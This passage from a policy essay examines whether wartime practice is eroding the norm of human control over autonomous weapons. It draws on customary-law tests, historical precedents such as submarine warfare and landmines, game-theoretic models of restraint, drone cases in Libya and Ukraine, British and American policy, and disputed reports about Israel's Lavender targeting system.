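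The study therefore gives good evidence that operators' role has shrunk, at least in some uses. It gives weaker evidence that states regard the smaller role as appropriate, which is the claim that matters for a norm. To support that claim, Bode relies on how governments talk about such weapons, or avoid talking about them. *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a report on her project from the European Union's research portal, CORDIS, says that some states in the autonomous weapons debate ignored existing systems, some argued that these were a separate matter because they have human operators, and others praised them as best practice. None of these reactions involves asking whether the operators have enough control.

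Even opponents of autonomous weapons accepted some of these systems. Bode and Watts cite a 2020 publication by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which judged that the Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. The campaign reasoned that both systems operate within tight limits, attack munitions instead of people, and let a person override them.

Those reasons suggest a narrower norm than the one Bode and Watts describe. States and campaigners may accept a minimal human role against incoming missiles because the targets are objects and there is no time for a larger role. That acceptance need not extend to attacks on trucks in a town. However, Bode (2023) argues in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that existing weapons have already shaped how states think about human control in general. The Geneva dispute over the word "identify" gives this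 view some support because it concerned whether new rules would cover weapons already in service. Existing practice influenced the terms of that negotiation, although states did not exempt those weapons in the end.

### When practice becomes law

Many kinds of habit can shape what soldiers consider normal, but lawyers apply a more demanding test for whether repeated conduct has created a rule. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) distinguishes the legal term "state practice" from "state practices" in the everyday sense, meaning whatever states regularly do. Only some of these practices count towards customary law.

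The standard guide to when practice becomes law is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote for courts and governments. The practice behind a customary rule must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any set period. States must also follow it because they believe that the law requires or permits it. Without that belief, the practice is only a habit, like the gun salutes that navies exchange.

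Public statements, official legal opinions, diplomatic letters and court decisions can all be evidence of acceptance, and so can silence. Under the Commission's conclusions, a failure to react over time may show acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government's silence does not show acceptance of a practice it had no way of knowing about. Critics of an earlier draft still urged extreme caution about treating silence as acceptance, because some states lack the means to respond to everything that others do.

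Lawyers disagree about how much silence proves. Some took other governments' silence about American targeted killings as support for a broader right of self-defence, while others denied that silence could change the law. Bode thinks silence only adds to the uncertainty.

A second part of the test concerns violations. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), Nicaragua accused the United States of using force against it, including by mining its waters and supporting armed rebels. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence. The judges had to determine the customary rule on the use of force even though states had often broken it.

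The judges held that practice need not conform perfectly to a rule. It is enough that states generally comply and that deviations are mostly treated as breaches rather than signs of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the excuse is valid. But the customary rule may shift if a state claims a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states share that position in principle.

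### Open use, secret use and denial

The results of these tests depend on what a state says about its weapons. Suppose a government regularly uses drones like those in the earlier example, which hunt over a town for hours and can't be called back.

If the government announces this and publishes an opinion that the law permits it, its conduct counts as practice and its opinion as evidence of acceptance. Other states then know enough to respond. Widespread protest would probably prevent a customary right from forming. If most governments stayed silent for years and several copied the method, the case for such a right would be much stronger.

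The government might instead argue that it respected human control because a commander had studied the area before launch. Under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, this defence confirms that commanders must exercise judgment, but it also stretches "judgment" to cover a decision made hours earlier and far away. The court's test works well when a rule is clear and a state pleads an exception. It works less well when a rule is vague, because a state can redefine the main term instead of pleading an exception, and the rule survives while requiring less and less.

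The text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 and the UN vote for negotiations in October make it hard to claim that the world has silently accepted attacks without human control. Calls for a treaty carry a risk, because a state that demands a new rule may seem to admit that existing law contains none. Bode observes that humanitarian law does not expressly require that weapons remain under human control, and she finds that requirement in the law's spirit. Governments can reduce the risk by declaring that existing law already requires human control and that a treaty would only make that requirement explicit.

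Secret use has almost no effect on customary law, because other states cannot accept or reject conduct they don't know about. According to the United Nations commentaries, confidential conduct can hardly contribute to a customary rule until someone reveals it. But instructors can still teach a secret method and engineers can still design for it, so secret use can build a strong habit within the armed forces without creating any law. To become an international norm, the habit would still have to spread, perhaps through arms sales or joint training, and outsiders would struggle to observe that.

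Denial is a mixed case. One example involves the Kargu-2, the Turkish drone at the centre of the dispute over Libya. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, compares what its manufacturer, STM, said before and after the UN report of 2021. STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but after the report it insisted that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. A company's statements are not state practice, but a government could change its account in the same way.

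A government that denies using a weapon autonomously claims no right to do so, so its conduct gives little support to a new legal rule. The denial may even strengthen the existing standard because it suggests that the government expects others to disapprove, though it may have other motives, such as protecting a technical secret. Denial also makes it harder for other states to protest, since they must first establish what happened.

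Bode describes two ways practice might affect humanitarian law. It could change how states understand core provisions, or the provisions could stay the same while armed forces follow another standard alongside them. Open use seems more likely to lead to the first result, since governments would have to argue about the law. Secret and denied use would favour the second, in which the written law stays unchanged but loses importance.

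### Submarines and the sentence of Admiral Dönitz

Submarine warfare is a hard test for both the social and legal theories, because navies on both sides of the Second World War broke a rule their governments had recently reaffirmed.

Under the older law of naval war, a warship generally had to stop a merchant ship and bring the people on board to safety before sinking it. A large surface ship could do this, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was exposed to gunfire and ramming, and it had no room to take people aboard. Germany sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, most extensively from 1917.

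States responded by restating the rule in a protocol, signed in London in November 1936, that placed submarines under the same duties as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before placing its passengers, crew and papers in safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was close enough. Germany accepted the protocol the same month.

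The restraint did not last. A German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. The captain had exceeded his orders, but Germany loosened those orders over the following months. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which gave Germany an argument for treating them as part of the war effort. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, would be sunk on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

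In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg judged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. His lawyer had obtained written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

The judges did not find Dönitz guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that his order to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones violated the 1936 protocol. They reasoned that navies had used such zones in the First World War, and that the states that wrote the protocol knew this but made no exception for the zones. However, they declined to base his sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare, citing the Skagerrak order and Nimitz's answers. Dönitz received ten years in prison on other grounds.

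The rule still stood, but Allied practice had removed the punishment for breaking it. This supports part of Bode and Huelss's argument, because sinking ships on sight had become standard procedure in rival navies, and this influenced what a court was willing to punish. The judgment also counts against any claim that practice simply replaces law, since the judges upheld the protocol after years of massive violations. However, this is a single case, and the victorious powers had an obvious interest in not condemning their own admirals.

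Later guidance turned some wartime naval practice into exceptions to the rule protecting merchant ships. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an experts' restatement of the law of naval war, still protects merchant ships in general, but a merchant ship can become a lawful target if it sails in an enemy convoy, assists enemy intelligence or carries weapons that could damage a warship.

Submarines are most comparable to autonomous weapons where obeying a rule would cancel the weapon's main advantage. A submarine had to give up concealment to warn its target, and a drone that must keep a radio link so that someone can recall it may be useless under jamming. If the history of submarines is a guide, such a rule can survive in law and still fail to restrain combatants in a serious war.

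### Blinding lasers and landmines

States agreed on a rule against blinding lasers before their use had spread. In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for such a ban for years. The technology was close to use. A Chinese company was marketing a portable laser weapon, and the US Army was developing its own until the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn. Blinding lasers have not become a regular weapon of war since.

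The protocol banning blinding laser weapons required armies to give up fairly little. They could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical sensors, even if one of these blinded somebody by accident. The forbidden purpose was easy to describe, and no army had yet built its training around it. Bode and Huelss recount that in 2016 China named this protocol as a model for rules on autonomous weapons, though it did not define which weapons it meant.

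Autonomous targeting as a whole fits that model poorly. It has many military uses, states have argued for years over its definition, and armed forces have relied on some forms of it since the 1970s. The narrower category of weapons that use sensors to select individual people as targets might fit better. Apart from mines, these weapons are still uncommon, so a ban would disrupt fewer established routines. The success with lasers suggests that such a ban would be easier to achieve before the weapons spread.

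For much of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel landmines as ordinary equipment, with stocks, manuals and training courses, so their use had all the marks of a procedural norm. Then campaigners and the ICRC drew attention to the civilians whom mines killed and maimed long after wars had ended. States adopted a complete ban in 1997, and more than 160 have joined it. The United States never did, yet it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Public debate can therefore overturn a well-established practice and even influence governments that reject the resulting treaty.

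An accepted standard can also weaken. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a vast scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines to defend their borders. Their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Other members objected because the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends.

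The five countries withdrew from the treaty rather than breaking it. They gave notice and waited the required six months, which implies that they considered themselves bound until then. Their conduct was legal, but it still weakened the treaty. Five democracies that had renounced these weapons now present them as a legitimate means of defence, which may make it easier for the next threatened country to leave. The ban has not collapsed, since most members have stayed.

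### Does frequent violation make a norm?

A sceptic can reply that this confuses what is common with what is accepted. Police in many countries torture prisoners, but torture has not become an accepted standard. Governments conceal it, deny it and sometimes punish it. The judges in the Nicaragua case reasoned similarly about unlawful force. On this view, even hundreds of attacks without human control would prove only that armies had repeatedly behaved badly.

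The objection works only against a cruder version of the theory than Bode's. In her article on contested norms, she writes that not every practice produces or changes a norm, that it matters how many actors follow a practice and who they are, and that whether a disputed practice gains full acceptance remains an open, empirical question.

If praise, silence and secrecy all count as evidence that a practice has become a norm, almost nothing could count against the theory that repeated practice turns into an accepted standard. To test the theory, researchers need signs of acceptance that do not depend on how often the practice occurs. They could look at whether manuals prescribe it, whether commanders discipline people for it, and whether governments admit to it. They could also look at who has to justify themselves, because a person who departs from a norm is normally expected to explain why.

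By these measures, a minimal human role in missile defence is probably an accepted standard. States buy and operate the systems openly, train crews to use the automatic mode, and describe some of the systems as models of good practice. But this acceptance has limits. After the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, the US Army returned some control to people by requiring its crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before engaging.

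Unsupervised attacks on people do not pass the same tests. Manufacturers deny them, most governments call for human control, and no state has openly claimed a general right to do without it. Whatever happens in secret, such attacks still violate the public standard.

Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to strike, and Bode reports that at least 15 militaries have them in service. Most manufacturers describe an operator who is in or on the loop, but many also hint that the weapon could attack without one. Buyers can read this as a promise of human control or of autonomy. Which reading prevails will depend largely on what militaries train their operators to do when the radio link fails or time to decide runs out.

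## Why armed forces reduce human control in wartime

Commanders usually reduce human control by handing one step to software to solve a narrow problem, such as a drone that loses its signal or a headquarters with more possible targets than staff to check them. Few set out to remove people from decisions about force. Four pressures push commanders to hand over these steps: jammed radio links, the speed of the enemy, a shortage of operators, and the fear that a rival will give up human control first.

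### Jammed radio links

A pilot who flies an attack drone by radio watches the video from its camera and can steer it away if the truck ahead turns out to be full of civilians. A jammer near the target cuts both the video and the controls, often in the last seconds of flight.

The usual remedy for a lost signal is homing software, which steers the drone to a target the pilot has already marked. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine used AI for this "last mile" in several drone models before fully autonomous drones appeared. The pilot still chooses the target but, once the signal is lost, can no longer take a last look at it or call off the attack.

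If the radio link is likely to fail before the drone reaches the target area, the pilot can't mark a target, so the drone needs software that finds targets by itself. Engineers may then leave out the radio, so that no human can choose the target or recall the drone. Russia's V2U is a drone of this type, according to the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025).

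Armed forces can respond to jamming without making their drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which a radio jammer cannot block. A cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it preserves the pilot's view until impact. An army could also program its drones to abort when the signal drops and accept that it will lose some of them. Commanders facing jamming therefore choose whether to accept such limits and losses to keep human control.

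Autonomous drones are also vulnerable to interference. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Latvian military discussed the theory that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong plant by themselves.

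### The speed of the enemy

Automatic air defences react to an incoming missile faster than a human operator can, so armed forces let them fire without a person approving each shot. POST, the British Parliament's science office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use such systems.

Speed also matters when an army hunts targets that are exposed only briefly, such as a launcher that fires and drives away. If the launcher leaves after five minutes and approval takes ten, the army must shorten the approval or lose the target. It can delegate the decision from a general to a junior officer, then automate some of the checks, and finally let a sensor pass coordinates straight to a gun. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses this last step as a possibility. A drone would investigate an object detected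 by a satellite and immediately send the object's position to an artillery unit, with no person in between.

The pace of attacks has already risen. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes, about 75 an hour, in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* recounts that the head of the British Army, Sir Roly Walker, has said a targeting network called ASGARD needs only seconds or minutes for work that might once have taken hours or even days. He was presenting a prototype, so his figures are a promise about future combat.

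The argument from speed is weaker for most other targets. A supply depot, for example, will still be there after a lawyer has reviewed the target. A fast system may also waste ammunition on decoy radio signals. Tollast and colleagues warn that quick, decentralised strikes can wear down an opponent without defeating it, because nobody has coordinated them around a plan.

### Too few operators

One European general has said he wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At one minute per target, seven analysts could do the work. An army that is short of staff will be tempted to give each target only that minute of a person's attention.

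Software can also make the shortage permanent. Tollast and colleagues note that digital targeting platforms reduce the number of staff an army needs by automating many of their tasks or making them redundant. If commanders later want more careful checks, they may no longer have the people to do them.

Drone pilots are scarce at the front. They need training, usually fly one drone at a time, and, Kramer reports, have become prime targets in Ukraine. A drone that needs no pilot saves labour and protects soldiers. A smaller step is to let one crew send several drones that coordinate with each other. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in 2025 in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and jointly determined when to strike.

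### Fear that a rival will go first

Armed forces also feel pressure to reduce human control because they expect their adversaries to disregard it. Unlike the other pressures, this one applies in peacetime too. Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in late May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove that person when required "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". British practitioners often told Tollast and colleagues something similar: enemies do not feel bound by legal and ethical safeguards, so slowing one's own operations to observe them is an unacceptable risk.

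Officials who fear a rival reduce human control through policy. They relax a rule, shorten a review, or order a weapon with an autonomous mode in case they need it one day. Once the weapon is in service, a commander can reduce human control just by switching on that mode.

Carns's argument depends on a guess about what other states will do. Game theory can help show when that guess should matter.

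### Two games about keeping control

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to keep or drop human control over attacks, without knowing what the other will decide. The table shows the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state's payoffs mirror these. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

| The state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
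|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | Keeps control | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps control | Drops control | 0 | 0 |
| Drops control | Keeps control | 4 | 3 |
| Drops control | Drops control | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by dropping human control, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps control, the state gets 4 points by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops control, the state gets 1 point by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. Dropping control therefore gains the state 1 point, however likely the rival is to keep control. Both states drop control and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

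The assurance game differs only in that mutual restraint is worth more than a lone advantage. A government might see things this way if it thought unsupervised weapons useful but still preferred a world in which neither side had them. If *p* is the chance the state gives to its rival showing restraint, keeping control is worth 4*p* and dropping it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Keeping control is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. At 60 percent, keeping control is worth 2.4 and dropping it 2.2. At 40 percent, the values are 1.6 and 1.8, so dropping control is better.

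Trust or distrust alone can therefore change the outcome of the assurance game. If Moscow takes Carns's remark as a forecast of British conduct, it has a reason to lower its estimate of *p*, and its preparations will then seem to prove him right. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by dropping control.

Verification, such as inspections or shared records of attacks, gives each side grounds for trust in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if discovery has consequences. Suppose a state caught dropping control suffers a penalty of 2, perhaps through sanctions or lost arms supplies. Since dropping control brings an advantage of 1, restraint is the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds one half.

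Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. If each responds to the other's first breach by permanently abandoning human control, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice as long as a state values each round at least one third as much as the one before it. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, the required value rises to about 58 percent. A government that fears defeat within months will not value the future that much, so this kind of restraint is hardest to maintain in war.

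### Autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine

The first widely reported case of a possible autonomous attack came from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo described fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Turkish Kargu-2 drone among the weapons used against those troops and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers reported this as the first time a drone had killed people on its own. The panel's report is evidence that the Kargu-2 was on the battlefield, but it did not establish that one had been in autonomous mode during a particular attack or had killed anybody.

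Both sides in the war in Ukraine regularly use drones that home in on a target after a pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses about seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. These are wartime estimates, not results from controlled trials, and they do not measure how many of the targets were lawful. But even a much smaller improvement would give commanders a strong reason to adopt the software.

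Less is known about drones that find their own targets. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine uses the Saker Scout, which can locate and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. These capabilities do not show how often crews let the drone attack without approval. The newspaper says only that Russia's Lancet is thought to attack autonomously, with an unclear degree of human involvement.

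Ukraine has also tested weapons with no human control after launch. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist in June 2026 about a trial two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The drones sent back no video. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) explains that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. This evidence is thin because soldiers near a front line die in many ways.

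Officially, Ukraine is more restrained. Company representatives said the Ukrainian government bans AI in the final stage of an attack, and a commander told New Scientist that his pilots use only systems in which people make the crucial decisions. The ban seems to conflict with Kramer's account of AI steering Ukrainian drones over the last mile. Perhaps the representatives meant that software is allowed to guide the drone but not to choose its target.

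The best-documented case of a fully autonomous attack is a Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, but Ukrainian officers and investigators told Kramer that it then selected its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

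They based this on the wreckage of the drone and others like it. Meduza (2026) notes that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of objects it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but the rest of the analysis comes from one party to the war. Bondar called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The OECD's entry on the V2U mentions attacks on groups of people at markets as early as 2025, but it is a short machine-written summary with much less detail.

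Because people chose the petrol station, this drone had far less freedom than one that roams over a city. It would still count as autonomous under the CCW's draft definition.

### A new American command

On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest in today's forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). He was complaining more about how slowly the military buys weapons than about how slowly people operate them.

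In early December the command was still a plan. Its organisers intended to consult Congress before the end of the year, because a new command of this kind needs legislation, and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Vincent reports that if Congress does not act, the organisers expect the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. Their stated mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

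The plan could affect human control indirectly, even though it does not relax the Pentagon's rules on human judgment. A force that buys thousands of drones will need many more operators or will have to give each operator more drones. The organisers seem aware of this staffing problem, since they planned to direct the armed services to create career fields for robotics.

### From British policy to British plans

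Britain shows how a government can move towards less human control without changing its formal policy. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and thought no state should. But it had declined to support proposals for a ban, as Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology that allows autonomous drones* (2023) noted.

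In February 2026, the government began a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, and some officials wanted human involvement in choosing targets to become optional. Carns insisted that his view was consistent with the existing policy. That is possible only because the term "context-appropriate" is so flexible that a minister can argue that very little human involvement is appropriate on a jammed battlefield. Carns also pointed out that some British missiles in service already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them".

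The Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect British sensors, commanders and weapons, may bring the more far-reaching change. Tollast and colleagues report that one of the strategic principles of the ministry's targeting organisation is "automation by default, human by exception". The 2022 policy would require a special justification for a weapon without human involvement, but under the new principle an officer might have to explain why a person should perform a step. In Bode and Huelss's account, working rules of this sort can change the meaning of a public commitment without any debate about it.

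The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for companies that want to supply the project, combines the principle "Assume automation; prove trust" with a requirement for audit trails that nobody can alter. The principle need not mean that machines fire weapons, because most automation in targeting does other work. Software may merge radar tracks, for example, or direct a drone to look at something again. The guide also states that humans need to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the ...". This sentence is supposed to guarantee human control, but read literally it leaves the decisions to the machine. The ministry probably meant the reverse, since in the accompanying scenario software ranks the targets and human operators validate the results.

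Another of the project's principles is that assurance, legality, ethics and security must speed up operations and not constrain them. Under this principle, a legal check could hardly stop an attack, because it would never be allowed to delay one. Tollast and colleagues argue that safeguards by their nature slow a process down, because they are extra steps.

It is uncertain how much of this will reach the battlefield. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government promised a first working version of the targeting web in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* warned that organisational and funding problems could make the targets "more aspirational than assured". Funding for autonomous systems is more definite. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts it at more than $6.6 billion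 by 2030.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe an agreement of August 2026 that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Software trained on wartime data can learn the habits of the people who produced it. If Ukrainian crews marked targets in a hurry, British software might learn to treat the evidence they relied on as sufficient.

### Which game fits the evidence

The choice to use homing software looks like a prisoner's dilemma, or an even simpler case. The software raises the hit rate whatever the enemy does, so neither side in Ukraine has a military reason to give it up alone. The same is true of automatic missile defence, although most governments do not regret the outcome in that case.

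Diplomatic behaviour fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. When China and the United States refused to sign the 2026 summit text on military AI, other governments became more hesitant. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, the refusals should have made no difference to them. Carns reasons in a similar way, since he would remove the human because others will. The evidence is not conclusive, because a government that wants autonomous weapons for its own reasons can also use its rivals as an excuse.

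Ukraine fits neither game well. Its enemy appears to have dropped human control in some attacks, and in both games the best reply is to do the same. Yet Ukraine reportedly keeps a ban, at least in public. Some of its likely reasons are not in the table. Unsupervised drones may hit Ukrainian troops, Ukraine depends on allies who care about humanitarian law, and its commanders may think restraint is right. If such reasons add more than one point to the value of keeping control, restraint becomes the better choice in both games, whatever the rival does.

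Whether states will agree to limit autonomy in weapons probably depends on how it is used. They are unlikely to give up weapons that home in on a target a pilot has chosen. They are more likely to agree to limits on unsupervised searches for people in populated areas, which bring a smaller military advantage and a greater shared danger.

Verification would still be difficult because a supervised drone with an unused autonomous mode looks the same from outside as a drone that will use that mode. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could identify the mode of attack because the drone had no antenna and its computer was unencrypted. Russia can encrypt the computers in future drones at trivial cost.

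### The military case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue first that the weapons are necessary. A state under attack has a duty to defend its people, they say, and it cannot do so with drones that crash whenever the enemy jams them. They add that the state should not expose pilots to artillery fire if a machine could do the work instead.

They also argue that autonomous attacks can be lawful. Humanitarian law does not expressly require a person to approve each shot, and an attack's legality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect. Suppose a commander sends drones against an armoured column on an empty road, limits their search to ten square kilometres and 20 minutes, and has recent images that show no civilians there. The drones attack only vehicles with the shape and heat signature of a tank. That attack could satisfy the duties of distinction, proportionality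 and precaution, perhaps more easily than an artillery barrage on the same road.

Some experts even think that future weapons should be required to carry AI. They argue, in Kramer's summary, that an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera can at least make a decision before it strikes. Software that processes more data about each target might also identify it more reliably and estimate civilian harm better than a tired officer.

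The argument from necessity is strong for missile defence and for the last seconds of a drone's flight. It weakens as the machine takes over more of the choice, because armies then have other options, such as controlling the drone by cable, attacking fixed coordinates or not attacking. The legal argument holds on an empty road but is much weaker in a town.

The claim that autonomy makes attacks more discriminating still lacks evidence. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told a UK parliamentary committee that nobody had yet demonstrated gains in accuracy or reductions in civilian harm. In 2026, Tollast and colleagues still found little detailed public data on whether armies using the new systems carry out all the critical checks. Armed forces could supply some of that evidence by publishing their reviews of past strikes.

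Accuracy alone would not make an attack lawful. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had probably been trained to recognise propane tanks, and a better version would have hit them. Its operators had to decide before launching it whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target.

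## How a person can stay in the loop without exercising control

When armed forces use a decision-support system, a person still approves each strike. That person has control only if they can discover that a proposed target is wrong and stop the attack. Human control becomes nominal when reviewers have too little time, see only what the system shows them, can't refuse without getting into trouble, or must keep pace with software that continuously proposes targets.

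### Twenty teams and 5,000 targets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 review teams working around the clock, and its software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The teams have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes, or about 29 minutes per target. In that time a team can watch recent drone video, consult a map of schools and hospitals, check when someone last confirmed the target's location, and ask a lawyer about a doubtful case.

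An upgrade then raises the output to 5,000 targets a day. The same 20 teams now have, on average, less than six minutes per target, enough to read the software's summary and glance at an image. If half the targets arrive during a busy four-hour period, the teams have less than two minutes for each of those.

Mistaken approvals can grow faster than the list of targets. Suppose one proposed target in ten is wrong, and teams catch 80 percent of the wrong ones when they have 29 minutes for each target but only 40 percent when they have six. With 1,000 targets and 29 minutes for each, they approve 20 of the 100 wrong ones. With 5,000 targets and six minutes for each, they approve 300 of the 500 wrong ones. The number of targets has risen fivefold and the number of mistaken approvals fifteenfold, although the software's accuracy has not changed.

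More time helps reviewers only if they can check the software's proposal against independent evidence. If the software marks a house as a target because a suspected fighter's phone is inside, and the screen then shows the phone's location as supporting evidence, the reviewers are counting the same fact twice. They need a source the software did not use, such as fresh video of the house.

Refusal also has to be practical. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will tend to approve. Commanders have a further reason to follow the AI. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that a commander who trusts his own judgment and gets it wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who followed the AI can argue that he used the most advanced tool available.

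The pressure to keep up comes partly from staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The larger staff was slow, but it presumably included more people who might notice a mistake.

### Conflicting accounts of Lavender

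The best-known allegation of nominal control concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) based *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army depended on it almost completely in the first weeks.

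Abraham later explained the method in a +972 Magazine podcast interview, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. The program scanned data on Gaza's more than two million people and rated how likely each was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then chose a threshold and treated everyone rated above it as a member.

One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to the voice. Common Dreams quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

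The officers put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10 percent. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit persuaded the army to approve extensive use of the program after checking a random sample and concluding that it was 90 percent accurate. If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Listening for a male voice would reveal few of these errors. It might show that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son. The errors also endangered other people, because the army often bombed suspects at home and, Abraham reports, accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

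The Israeli army rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since directives describe what analysts should do and the officers described what they did. B. also said that permission to bomb depended on a separate examination of collateral damage, so his 20 seconds may not have been the whole review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) treats the central issue as whether anyone analyses and vets a target between the machine's first assessment and the strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the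 early reports of strike decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the army's systems, but it finds enough evidence to conclude that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

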